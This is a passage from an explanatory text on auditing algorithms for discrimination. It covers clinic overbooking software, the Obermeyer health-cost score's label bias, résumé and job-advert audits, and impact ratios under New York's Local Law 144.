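Constructed cases can also test software that produces a schedule instead of a ranking. Clinics often book two patients into one slot because some people miss their appointments. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied software that predicts each patient's chance of not turning up, then looks for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's overtime and idle time.

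Suppose a clinic has three 20-minute slots for four patients and double-books the last slot. Two patients are from group A and each have a 90 per cent chance of attending, while the two from group B each have a 60 per cent chance. If both patients in the shared slot attend, one waits 20 minutes and the doctor finishes 20 minutes late.

| Who shares the last slot | Chance both attend | Expected wait, group A | Expected wait, group B | Total wait |
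|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from group A | 81% | 16.2 min | 0 | 16.2 min |
| One from each group | 54% | 5.4 min | 5.4 min | 10.8 min |
| Two from group B | 36% | 0 | 7.2 min | 7.2 min |

The software picks the last row, which has the least waiting and the least overtime, and all the waiting falls on group B. The objective counts group B's time at the same rate as everyone else's but doesn't account for how the waiting is divided.

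Samorani and colleagues found this pattern with data from a large American specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. The software put Black patients in overbooked slots disproportionately often, so they, including those who always turned up, waited longer on average. Long waits may discourage people from coming back, which would raise their predicted risk and lead the software to overbook them again.

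The researchers then changed the objective to minimise the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest. In the example, this selects the middle row. Group B's expected wait falls from 7.2 to 5.4 minutes, but the total rises by half. The trade-off was much smaller in a real clinic, which has many more patients and possible schedules. On both simulated and real clinic data, the new objective eliminated the racial gap without a significant increase in cost. The new objective requires the software to use each patient's race. The reported waits are also calculated from the schedules, so a clinic that adopted the new objective would still have to measure how long its patients actually wait.

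### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The formula selected only seven of more than 1,300 residents and fellows, doctors in training who were treating Covid patients. Guo and Hao (2020), in *This is the Stanford vaccine algorithm that left out frontline doctors*, report that it added points for age and for the amount of Covid among staff in the same job and department. Residents were mostly young, and many had no fixed location to enter into the formula because they rotate between departments.

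Testing the formula on two invented doctors would have exposed the problem before anyone received a dose. If a 60-year-old with a permanent post and a 29-year-old resident work on the same Covid ward, the formula ranks the resident far lower despite their equal exposure to patients. Stanford apologised and changed its plan after residents protested.

Evaluators have to guess which pairs of cases are worth comparing, because there can be too many to test them all. Trying just two values for each of the liver score's 28 inputs would produce 268 million cases. Patients and staff are a good source of guesses, as the 2015 warning about the five-year limit shows. Evaluators also need a formula to read or at least a calculator to run, and the IRS publishes neither for its audit scores.

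## Comparing real outcomes among people with the same score

An evaluator who cannot read or run a formula can still test it with records that show each person's score and what happened to them afterwards. The evaluator compares people from different groups who received the same score. If members of one group are consistently sicker than others with the same score, the score understates their need.

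In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) applied this method to the American health score that predicts medical costs. Hospitals and insurers use such scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Scores of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

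The researchers obtained a large academic hospital's records for 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients. Many patients appear in more than one year, so the records cover about 100,000 patient-years. The score's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

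A hospital records costs and illnesses for all its patients, whether or not they enter the programme, so it avoids the selective labels problem that the IRS has with returns it never audits. The programme could still distort the comparison by improving the health of high-scoring patients. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

### Checking the score against costs and health

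A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a score R and an outcome Y, the test is whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

at every value of R, where E is again the average. A score can pass this test for one outcome and fail it for another.

Step 1 tests the score against its own label, the next year's costs. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs, so an evaluator who ran only this test would have approved the score. In the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. At the median score, they averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

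Step 2 is to repeat the test with the outcome the programme exists to improve. Obermeyer and colleagues counted the chronic conditions active in the year the score covered. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8. Based on laboratory results and vital signs, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Going by earlier research, the difference in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

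Comparing average scores or selection rates would not have revealed the problem, because both appear to favour Black patients. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for white patients. They made up 11.9 per cent of patient-years but 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic cut-off, which implies selection rates of about 4.5 per cent for Black patients and 2.8 per cent for white patients. But Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, and their higher selection rate did not make up for the difference.

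### Why equally ill patients cost different amounts

Step 3 compares the label with need directly, without using the score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Some conditions cost more to treat than others, so Obermeyer and colleagues also compared patients with the same specific conditions. The gap was still $1,144. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

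This gap explains the results of the first two steps. If Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, they have to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. This is an example of label bias, a systematic difference between a model's label and the outcome that matters. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that label bias is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

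Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

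The gap also appears beyond a single hospital. Wallace, Lollo and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, studied 1.97 million people on Medicaid in three states. Medicaid is public insurance for people with low incomes, and it charges patients little or nothing for care. Spending on Black adults was $413 a year lower than on white adults of the same age, sex, postcode and recorded health. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports that, in national survey data, Black patients in the most expensive tenth are less healthy than white patients in the same tenth.

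### Swapping patients and changing the label

Step 4 estimates how many places the bias affects. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which would move roughly 860 of about 3,000 places.

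Step 5 is to train new models on other labels and see whom they select. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same method and left out race. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest.

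| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the group. The hospital would become somewhat worse at finding its most expensive patients, but almost no worse at finding those with high avoidable costs.

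The best retrained model selects a group that is 26.7 per cent Black, far below the 46.5 per cent that the swaps produce. To see one reason, suppose a programme has four places for eight patients. A cost score selects three white patients with 1, 2 and 5 conditions and a Black patient with 8. It leaves out two Black patients with 4 and 6 conditions and two white patients with 7 and 9.

| Method | White patients selected (conditions) | Black patients selected (conditions) | Black share |
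|---|---|---|---|
| Cost score | 1, 2, 5 | 8 | 25% |
| Swaps between white and Black patients | 5 | 4, 6, 8 | 75% |
| Ranking everyone by illness | 7, 9 | 6, 8 | 50% |

Each swap replaces a white patient with a Black one, so the swaps never admit the two sickest white patients outside the programme. Ranking everyone by illness admits those two patients as well.

The swaps also use the conditions that patients turned out to have, whereas a retrained model has to predict them. Finally, the two exercises have different baselines. The commercial score selected a group that was 17.7 per cent Black, while the cost model trained on the hospital's own data selected one that was 14.1 per cent Black. Changing the label therefore raised the share from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent, and this rise is the better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The swap figure is also less certain than it looks, because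 *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of undated slides by Mullainathan, gives 36.1 per cent for the same kind of swap and does not explain the difference.

### Which patients the score underrates

Comparing whole racial groups cannot distinguish between two explanations for a gap. The score may underrate one type of patient regardless of race, and Black patients may more often be of that type. Or it may underrate Black patients compared with white patients of the same type.

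Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, found both in the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the confidential records. They converted the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. They then used part of the data to sort patients into five types by the features that best predict illness and tested the score on patients they had set aside.

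The score predicted 1.35 conditions on average, almost exactly the actual 1.36. But it predicted too many conditions for the four healthier types of patient and 0.78 too few for the type with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, which made up a third of the total. That type accounted for 49 per cent of Black patient-years and 33 per cent of white patient-years. Within it, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'.

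Modenesi and colleagues compared two simpler models that differed only in their training label. Training on chronic conditions instead of costs removed any detectable error for each type of patient but left an overall racial gap of 0.13 conditions. The model trained on costs also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, so a hospital using it would tend to pass over men who were as ill as the women it selected. The commercial score had a much smaller gap between the sexes, of 0.11. The data were synthetic, so these numbers may not hold for the hospital's real patients.

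### What doctors and the manufacturer changed

Doctors could have corrected the score's errors, because the score did not determine enrolment on its own, but they corrected few of them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled in the programme, who accounted for 1.3 per cent of patient-years. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated other ways of filling the same number of places at each level of the score. The Black share was 18.3 per cent when patients were chosen at random and 26.9 per cent when those with the worst predicted health were chosen.

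The patients whom doctors enrolled had 3.3 per cent of all active chronic conditions, about the same share as the randomly chosen patients and half the share of the patients with the worst predicted health. Doctors may have had less choice than in the simulations, which leave out practical limits on enrolment, such as which practice a patient attends.

Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum, which makes the score, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other information to select patients. The enrolment data are good evidence against this objection. Doctors at this hospital had other information about their patients, and the Black share of those enrolled was still within a percentage point of what random choice would have produced.

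The manufacturer also repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the company then kept its model but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 per cent. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the new label includes health, which is what the test measures. The result does not show how many more Black patients got into a programme or became healthier.

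It is unclear how many health systems still use cost-based scores. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, call predicting future medical expenses "a common strategy" for choosing patients, but they cite the 2019 study for this. When that study came out, the researchers and the manufacturer planned to include a better label in a future version of the score.

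### Need and benefit

The patients who would gain most from a programme may not be the sickest. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, use two decisions about rain to distinguish predicting an outcome from knowing whether an action will change it. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas are known to work, but someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Choosing patients by predicted need assumes that care management, like an umbrella, will help those who need it. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most, which may be wrong for people too ill for better-coordinated care to help much.

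This objection applies at least as strongly to costs, since a patient can have very expensive treatment that no programme could avoid. Care management works mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital. Avoidable costs are therefore probably closer to benefit than either total costs or a count of conditions, and training on them raised the Black share from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. So the total-cost label disadvantages Black patients even when need isn't measured by chronic conditions, although the size of the disadvantage depends on the measure. To measure benefit itself, an evaluator has to compare similar patients with and without the programme, ideally in a randomised trial.

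*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that developers sometimes set out to find expensive patients to reduce spending. Cost is then the actual goal, and some patients are left out as a consequence. But total costs are a poor label even for this purpose, because a programme can save only the costs that better care would avoid. The model trained on avoidable costs found 21.5 per cent of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total costs.

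A large calibration gap can also cause little loss. Coots and colleagues describe a diabetes model that ignores race and underestimates Asian patients' risk while overestimating white patients'. Adding race fixes most of the error but changes the screening recommendation for only 6 per cent of people. Most of them are near the cut-off, where screening does about as much good as harm, so the estimated overall benefit rises by just 0.2 per cent. The stakes are probably higher in care management, where places are scarce and the swaps would reassign more than a quarter of them. But to be sure, an evaluator would need to know how much each patient would benefit from a place.

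### Illness missing from the records

Recorded chronic conditions are also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have diabetes for years before anyone records it, and clinics in the United States enter diagnosis codes mainly for billing. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and patients' access to care instead of disease. If so, replacing costs with diagnoses may reduce label bias without removing it.

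In the hospital study, underdiagnosis probably makes the measured gap too small. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so doctors had fewer chances to diagnose them. When nobody can observe the true outcome, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether a finding holds under different assumptions about how the proxy relates to that outcome. For the gap of 4.8 to 3.8 conditions not to be real, the records would have to miss at least a fifth of white patients' conditions and none of Black patients'. The laboratory results make this even less likely because they depend less on a doctor's judgement than diagnoses do, although they exist only for patients who had the tests.

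Underdiagnosis could matter more in Wallace and colleagues' Medicaid data, where Black enrollees had fewer recorded conditions than white enrollees (an average of 0.42 against 0.48). Black adults also made fewer primary care visits (358 per 100 people a year against 449). Black enrollees may have been healthier, or doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. If doctors missed more, a score trained on diagnoses would still underestimate how sick Black patients are, and the $413 gap in spending would be too small because it adjusts for recorded health.

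An evaluator who tests a score only against diagnoses cannot resolve this. Modenesi and colleagues likewise note that their own method cannot detect bias in the outcome it uses. One solution is to collect a better measure for a sample of patients. Coots and colleagues describe a diabetes label that combines a past diagnosis with a blood test given to everyone in a national survey. The test finds people with undiagnosed diabetes.

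### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label is biased, giving a model extra information can worsen its predictions of the outcome that matters, even though it improves predictions of the label. Developers usually give a model all the data they have because they expect extra information to improve its predictions.

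They illustrate the problem with two people who have the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the area itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests that uses where people live as an input will therefore raise the risk score of the person less likely to offend.

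Their theorem gives a simple rule for a linear model. Take people who are alike on the features the model already uses, and consider adding one more feature. Let c be the amount by which one extra unit of that feature raises the model's prediction, and let b be the amount by which it raises the true outcome, in the same units. Adding the feature changes the model's mean squared error on the true outcome by

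c(c − 2b) × (variance of the feature among these people)

If c is positive, the feature helps only when b is more than half of c. Suppose that among equally ill patients, one extra unit of past spending raises predicted need by 1 (c = 1). Including past spending improves the predictions if that unit raises true need by 0.7 (b = 0.7), but makes them worse if it raises true need by only 0.3. But developers with a biased label usually cannot measure b.

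In the synthetic hospital data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could measure true need, which they defined as having at least three chronic diseases the following year. They trained two models to predict costs. One used 150 predictors, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that describe current health. Using the smaller model enrolled more patients with high needs and more Black patients, regardless of how many places the programme had.

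Wallace and colleagues estimated each Medicaid enrollee's spending from age, sex, eligibility category and diagnoses, without using past spending. At almost every level of estimated spending, Black enrollees cost less than white enrollees. A developer testing the estimate against costs would conclude that it was too high for Black people. Adding past spending would probably correct that overestimate and give Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients.

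In 2020 the consulting firm Milliman tested two of its own diagnosis-based models on Medicare patients and reported no indication of racial bias. That is plausible if excluding past spending from a model reduces bias, but the firm has a commercial interest in the result.

Choosing predictors carefully is still only a partial remedy. Manski, in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), discusses guidance in which Obermeyer and others state that a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they show only that the inputs affect the size of the bias. A hospital with health data to train on would do better to change the label.

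### Choosing a label before training

Developers consider more than validity when they choose a label. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they decide what to predict. The data scientists also wanted labels that were simple, easy to predict, usable in other settings and cheap to obtain, and some replaced a label that a model could not predict well. Costs meet most of these criteria, since insurers record them for everyone in the same units. The Society of Actuaries reinforced the use of costs when it judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used health risk models by how well they predicted costs.

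In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) propose AEquity, a method for comparing labels before training a full model. Among the patients a label marks as high-risk, it estimates how much data a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each racial group. If the label picks out similar patients in both groups, the two amounts should be about the same.

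Researchers tested AEquity on 1,024 patients from the health-cost example. With total costs as the label, the groups differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, there was no detectable difference. The results therefore supported the same label as the 2019 study, using a small fraction of its data.

This is an encouraging result, but a weak test of the method, because the researchers already knew which label was better. AEquity also measures how similar the selected patients are, not whether their needs are equal. Two groups could be equally easy for a model to learn even if one was much sicker. One group could also be harder to learn because the groups tend to have different diseases, without either being at a disadvantage. If doctors miss more illness in one group, AEquity's results will be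 based only on the flawed records.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a test for a model that has been trained but not yet deployed. The evaluator names an outcome that the model should predict and another that it should not, recalibrates the model's output to each, and compares the errors. The model passes only if the data show that it predicts the intended outcome better. In an example from university admissions, the test showed that the model predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but did not show that it predicted the intended outcome better than race. A model that does not pass may still be sound, because there may be too little data to tell.

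To apply this test to a care management score, a hospital could name three or more chronic conditions as the intended outcome and very high spending as the unintended one. The commercial score would probably not pass, because its developers trained it to predict spending.

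## Sending matched test applications from outside

Job applicants and outside researchers cannot see an employer's scoring formula or its records of other applicants, but anyone can apply for a job. A researcher who suspects the employer of treating some applicants worse can run a matched-pair audit by writing applications that are equivalent except for a signal of group membership, sending them to the employer and comparing the replies.

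Written applications avoid several problems with in-person audits, in which researchers train a Black tester and a white tester to dress and speak alike, then send both to interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, point out that no two testers look identical to an employer, and that testers who know the purpose of the study may behave differently because of it. In-person audits are also so expensive that researchers use only a few pairs, and one mismatched pair can distort the results.

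### Names on résumés

Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted real résumés from job sites and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. They used birth records to find first names much more common among Black or white babies, then dropped any that people in Chicago did not associate with the expected race. In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper adverts in Boston and Chicago, usually sending two stronger and two weaker résumés to each. Within each quality level, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding one, so differences between the résumés cannot explain a gap in callbacks.

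Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the 2,435 applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. A white-sounding name increased callbacks about as much as eight more years of experience did. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback is a crude measure, because it does not show who would have got the job or at what wage.

The audit also could not identify which employers discriminated. For 83 per cent of the adverts, no applicant got a callback. Applicants with white-sounding names got more callbacks for 8.4 per cent of adverts, and those with Black-sounding names got more for 3.5 per cent. With at most four résumés sent per advert, the result for any single advert could be luck.

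### Which employers discriminate

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, solved this problem by applying to the same companies many times. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large firms. They aimed for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county, and eight applications per job, half with distinctively Black names. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names.

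The gap varied widely between firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one firm at most. The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

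The other 85 firms may also discriminate. The margin of error for the whole experiment implies a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for a single firm that received 1,000 applications. The experiment would therefore usually fail to detect a firm with an average gap of 2 points.

Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms caused the differences between firms, because the gaps depended little on which outside company ran a firm's hiring website. Gaps were much smaller at firms whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, which suggests that centralised recruiting helps. Sending matched applications works the same way whether a person or a program reads them, and researchers now use the method on language models.

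The gap between groups can be somewhat larger than the loss to one of them. If a fifth of applicants are Black and employers have a fixed number of interviews to offer, equal treatment would raise the Black contact rate by 1.7 points, not the full 2.1, and lower the white rate by 0.4. Applicants may also avoid some of the loss by applying elsewhere. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, objects that audits survey the average firm, whereas discrimination in the market depends on the firms at the margin, where the affected workers find jobs. The objection matters more if discrimination is concentrated in a few firms, although applicants can avoid those firms only if they know which they are.

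### What a name signals

Employers may infer social class as well as race from a name. Among Massachusetts babies given the Black women's names in the 2004 study, 61 per cent had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 92 per cent for the white women's names. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore compared names within each race and sex. If class explained the gap, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks, but the correlation was slightly negative in all four groups. For example, 77 per cent of babies named Rasheed and 53 per cent of those named Leroy had mothers who had finished high school, but employers called back 3.0 per cent of applicants named Rasheed and 9.4 per cent of those named Leroy.

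None of these correlations was statistically significant, and each male name appeared on only about 70 résumés. Kline and colleagues used a longer list of names and also found no detectable difference between first names of the same race and sex. Neither test rules out that employers take every distinctively Black name as a sign of a poor background. That possibility affects the explanation more than the size of the loss, because the applicant loses the callback whatever the employer's reason. A more serious limitation is that many Black people do not have distinctively Black names, and these audits do not measure how employers treat them.

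### Unequal spread

Heckman's best-known objection is that an audit can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, even if the groups are equally productive on average. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, explains why. An employer sees the quality of a résumé, x, but not the applicant's other qualities, u, and wants to interview people for whom x + u is above some bar, c. Suppose u has the same average in both groups but a standard deviation of σ that differs between them. If u follows a normal curve, the share of a group that clears the bar is

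Φ((x − c)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z.

If the résumé falls 1.3 units short of the bar and σ is 1 for white applicants, 9.7 per cent of them clear it. If σ is 0.86 for Black applicants, only 6.5 per cent do, because fewer have a u high enough to make up the shortfall. These rates nearly match the callback rates in the 2004 study, even though the employer in this example applies no penalty for being Black. If the résumé were half a unit above the bar, 69 per cent of white applicants and 72 per cent of Black applicants would clear it, and the same employer would appear to favour Black applicants.

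Neumark proposes a correction for audits whose résumés vary in quality. A better résumé raises (x − c)/σ by less in the group with the larger σ, so comparing the increases in the two groups shows their relative spread. Any gap that remains after allowing for spread is the penalty. The table applies the idea to callback rates that Bertrand and Mullainathan report for résumés with below-average and above-average chances of a callback.

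| Names | Weaker résumés | Stronger résumés | Increase in (x − c)/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | 7.18% | 13.60% | 0.36 |
| Black-sounding | 5.37% | 8.60% | 0.24 |

The increases imply that σ is about 1.5 times as large for Black applicants. Heckman's objection could explain the gap only if σ were smaller for them, so on this evidence the raw gap understates the penalty. This rough calculation uses a few hundred callbacks and assumes, as Neumark's method does, that employers value the same credential equally in both groups. If they give less weight to Black applicants' credentials, that could explain the smaller increase without any difference in spread. Neumark's method can partly check this assumption when résumés differ in several ways, because each credential should give the same ratio.

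In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to the ten earlier studies with suitable data. The four housing studies still showed discrimination. In the six hiring studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some loss of significance is expected because estimating the spread as well makes the results noisier.

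The objection concerns why employers treat matched applicants differently, and whether the gap would be the same for stronger or weaker résumés. Even if the objection is correct, equivalent applications got different responses, and an employer who rejects a Black applicant because of a belief about how much Black applicants vary has still used race.

### Job adverts shown mostly to one sex

Advertising platforms use algorithms to decide who sees a job advert, and people cannot apply for a job they never hear about. To audit these algorithms, researchers buy adverts, choose the same audience for each, and compare who sees each one.

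When a user opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an automated auction. As Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination through optimization*, Facebook considers each bid, how likely people are to act on the advert and how relevant it seems to that user, so the highest bidder does not always win. Suppose an employer asks for as many clicks as possible within its budget. Showing an advert to 1,000 men costs $10, and to 1,000 women $12, because other advertisers bid more to reach women.

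| Advert | Men: clicks per 1,000 views | Men: clicks per dollar | Women: clicks per 1,000 views | Women: clicks per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill job | 20 | 2.00 | 15 | 1.25 |
| Cashier job | 15 | 1.50 | 25 | 2.08 |

A system that maximised clicks per dollar would spend the sawmill advert's whole budget on men, even though women click on it three-quarters as often as men do. The employer asked only for clicks, and the objective gives no weight to the women who would have wanted the job. Real delivery is less extreme, partly because platforms spread an advert's budget over time and avoid showing it to the same person repeatedly.

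Ali and colleagues found both parts of this mechanism on Facebook. When they ran identical adverts with different budgets, the audience was over 55 per cent male at very low budgets and under 45 per cent male at high ones, as one would expect if women cost more to reach. The content of the adverts had a larger effect. All the adverts had the same target audience, but in the most extreme cases, those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 per cent Black.

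Ali and colleagues tested whether this pattern arose because Facebook learned from who clicked. They made stereotypically male and female images so transparent that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the adverts to different audiences, so its software had probably classified the images and predicted who would be interested before anyone could respond to them.

A platform could reply that more men are qualified for lumber work. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications but have different proportions of men and women. In one pair, 98 per cent of Domino's delivery drivers were men, whereas more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.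 The two adverts in each pair ran at the same time for the same audience, so competition from other advertisers and differences in who was online affected both.

In all nine trials on Facebook, the audiences differed significantly, in the same direction as the existing workforces. On LinkedIn, only one of nine trials showed a significant difference, and it barely passed the threshold. If LinkedIn's delivery had no skew, nine tests at the 5 per cent level would still have a 37 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

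The LinkedIn result does not rule out a moderate skew. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so Imana and colleagues targeted men in some North Carolina counties and women in others, then inferred sex from location. In one trial this left about 450 usable views for each driver advert. Women accounted for 49 per cent of the Domino's views and 54 per cent of the Instacart views. With so few views, the test would usually miss a gap of less than about 6 points.

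Imana and colleagues first ran Facebook adverts with the objective of "conversions", meaning actions such as applying for the job. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gap between the sexes shrank for all three pairs of jobs, but it remained significant in at least two of three trials for each pair. The skew therefore appears to come partly from the advertiser's objective and partly from Facebook's own choices. These adverts ran in February 2021, and a platform can change its delivery system at any time, so auditors need to repeat such tests. The adverts for the whole study cost nearly $5,000.

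### Harm built into the files

Matched applications differ only in the group signal, so they can detect only different treatment of otherwise identical applications. The American health-cost score would have passed this test because race was not one of its inputs. It harmed Black patients because it relied on cost records that understated how ill they were.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, distinguish the "screener", an algorithm that scores each applicant, from the "trainer", an algorithm that uses past data to produce the screener that best meets an objective. Test applications reach only the screener. A disparity can also come from the objective given to the trainer, the choice of inputs, or disadvantages that people experienced before they applied. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to keep their training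 data and a record of the objective so that investigators can examine both.

A matched-pair audit can also flag a system that corrects for bias. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. An algorithm that knows applicants' race can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. It would then give different scores to two applications that differ only in race, and an auditor who compared only the scores would report discrimination.

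One remedy is to match people on what matters, such as how ill they are, instead of on their files. An auditor of the health score could invent two equally ill patients and give the Black patient $1,801 less in past spending, the average gap in the hospital's records. The score would probably rank that patient lower. But the auditor would need the hospital's records to know how large that gap is. Résumé audits match people on their files. They give Black and white applicants equivalent work histories, so they miss earlier discrimination that has left some real applicants with less experience to list.

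Advertising audits partly avoid this problem because real users see the adverts, and differences in their past behaviour can affect what the platform shows them. Facebook also lets advertisers choose the objective, so Imana and colleagues could compare two, but a job applicant cannot change the objective of an employer's screening software.

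## Auditing hiring tools when rejected applicants are never observed

Employers have records that outside testers never see, including every application and what their software did with it. The audits that regulators most often require use little of this information. They only compare how often the tool selects applicants from each group.

### The impact ratio

Suppose a screening tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from group A (30 per cent) and 30 of 150 from group B (20 per cent). A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so group B's is 20/30, or 0.67. Under a guideline called the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal test of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity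 Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal workplace civil rights laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

The ratio does not account for sample size. Selecting 6 of 20 applicants from one group and 3 of 15 from another also gives 0.67, but with so few people, chance alone would often produce a gap that large.

The ratio of the two groups' selection rates also does not show whether the tool treats equally able people alike. Suppose 90 of the 200 applicants in group A and 45 of the 150 in group B could do the job well, and the tool selects two-thirds of the capable applicants in each group and no one else. The selection rates are then 30% and 20%, and the low ratio comes entirely from who applied. A high ratio can also hide unequal treatment. The American health-cost score selected Black patients more often than white patients, but not as often as their illnesses warranted.

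Selection rates leave out people who never apply. If the job advert had put off 50 of the group B applicants whom the tool rejected, B's selection rate would be 30 out of 100 and its ratio a perfect 1, even though no more of its members would have been hired. The women to whom Facebook did not show the lumber adverts are also missing from an employer's figures.

### What New York's audit law produced

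New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and race every year, and must post a summary online. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age or disability.

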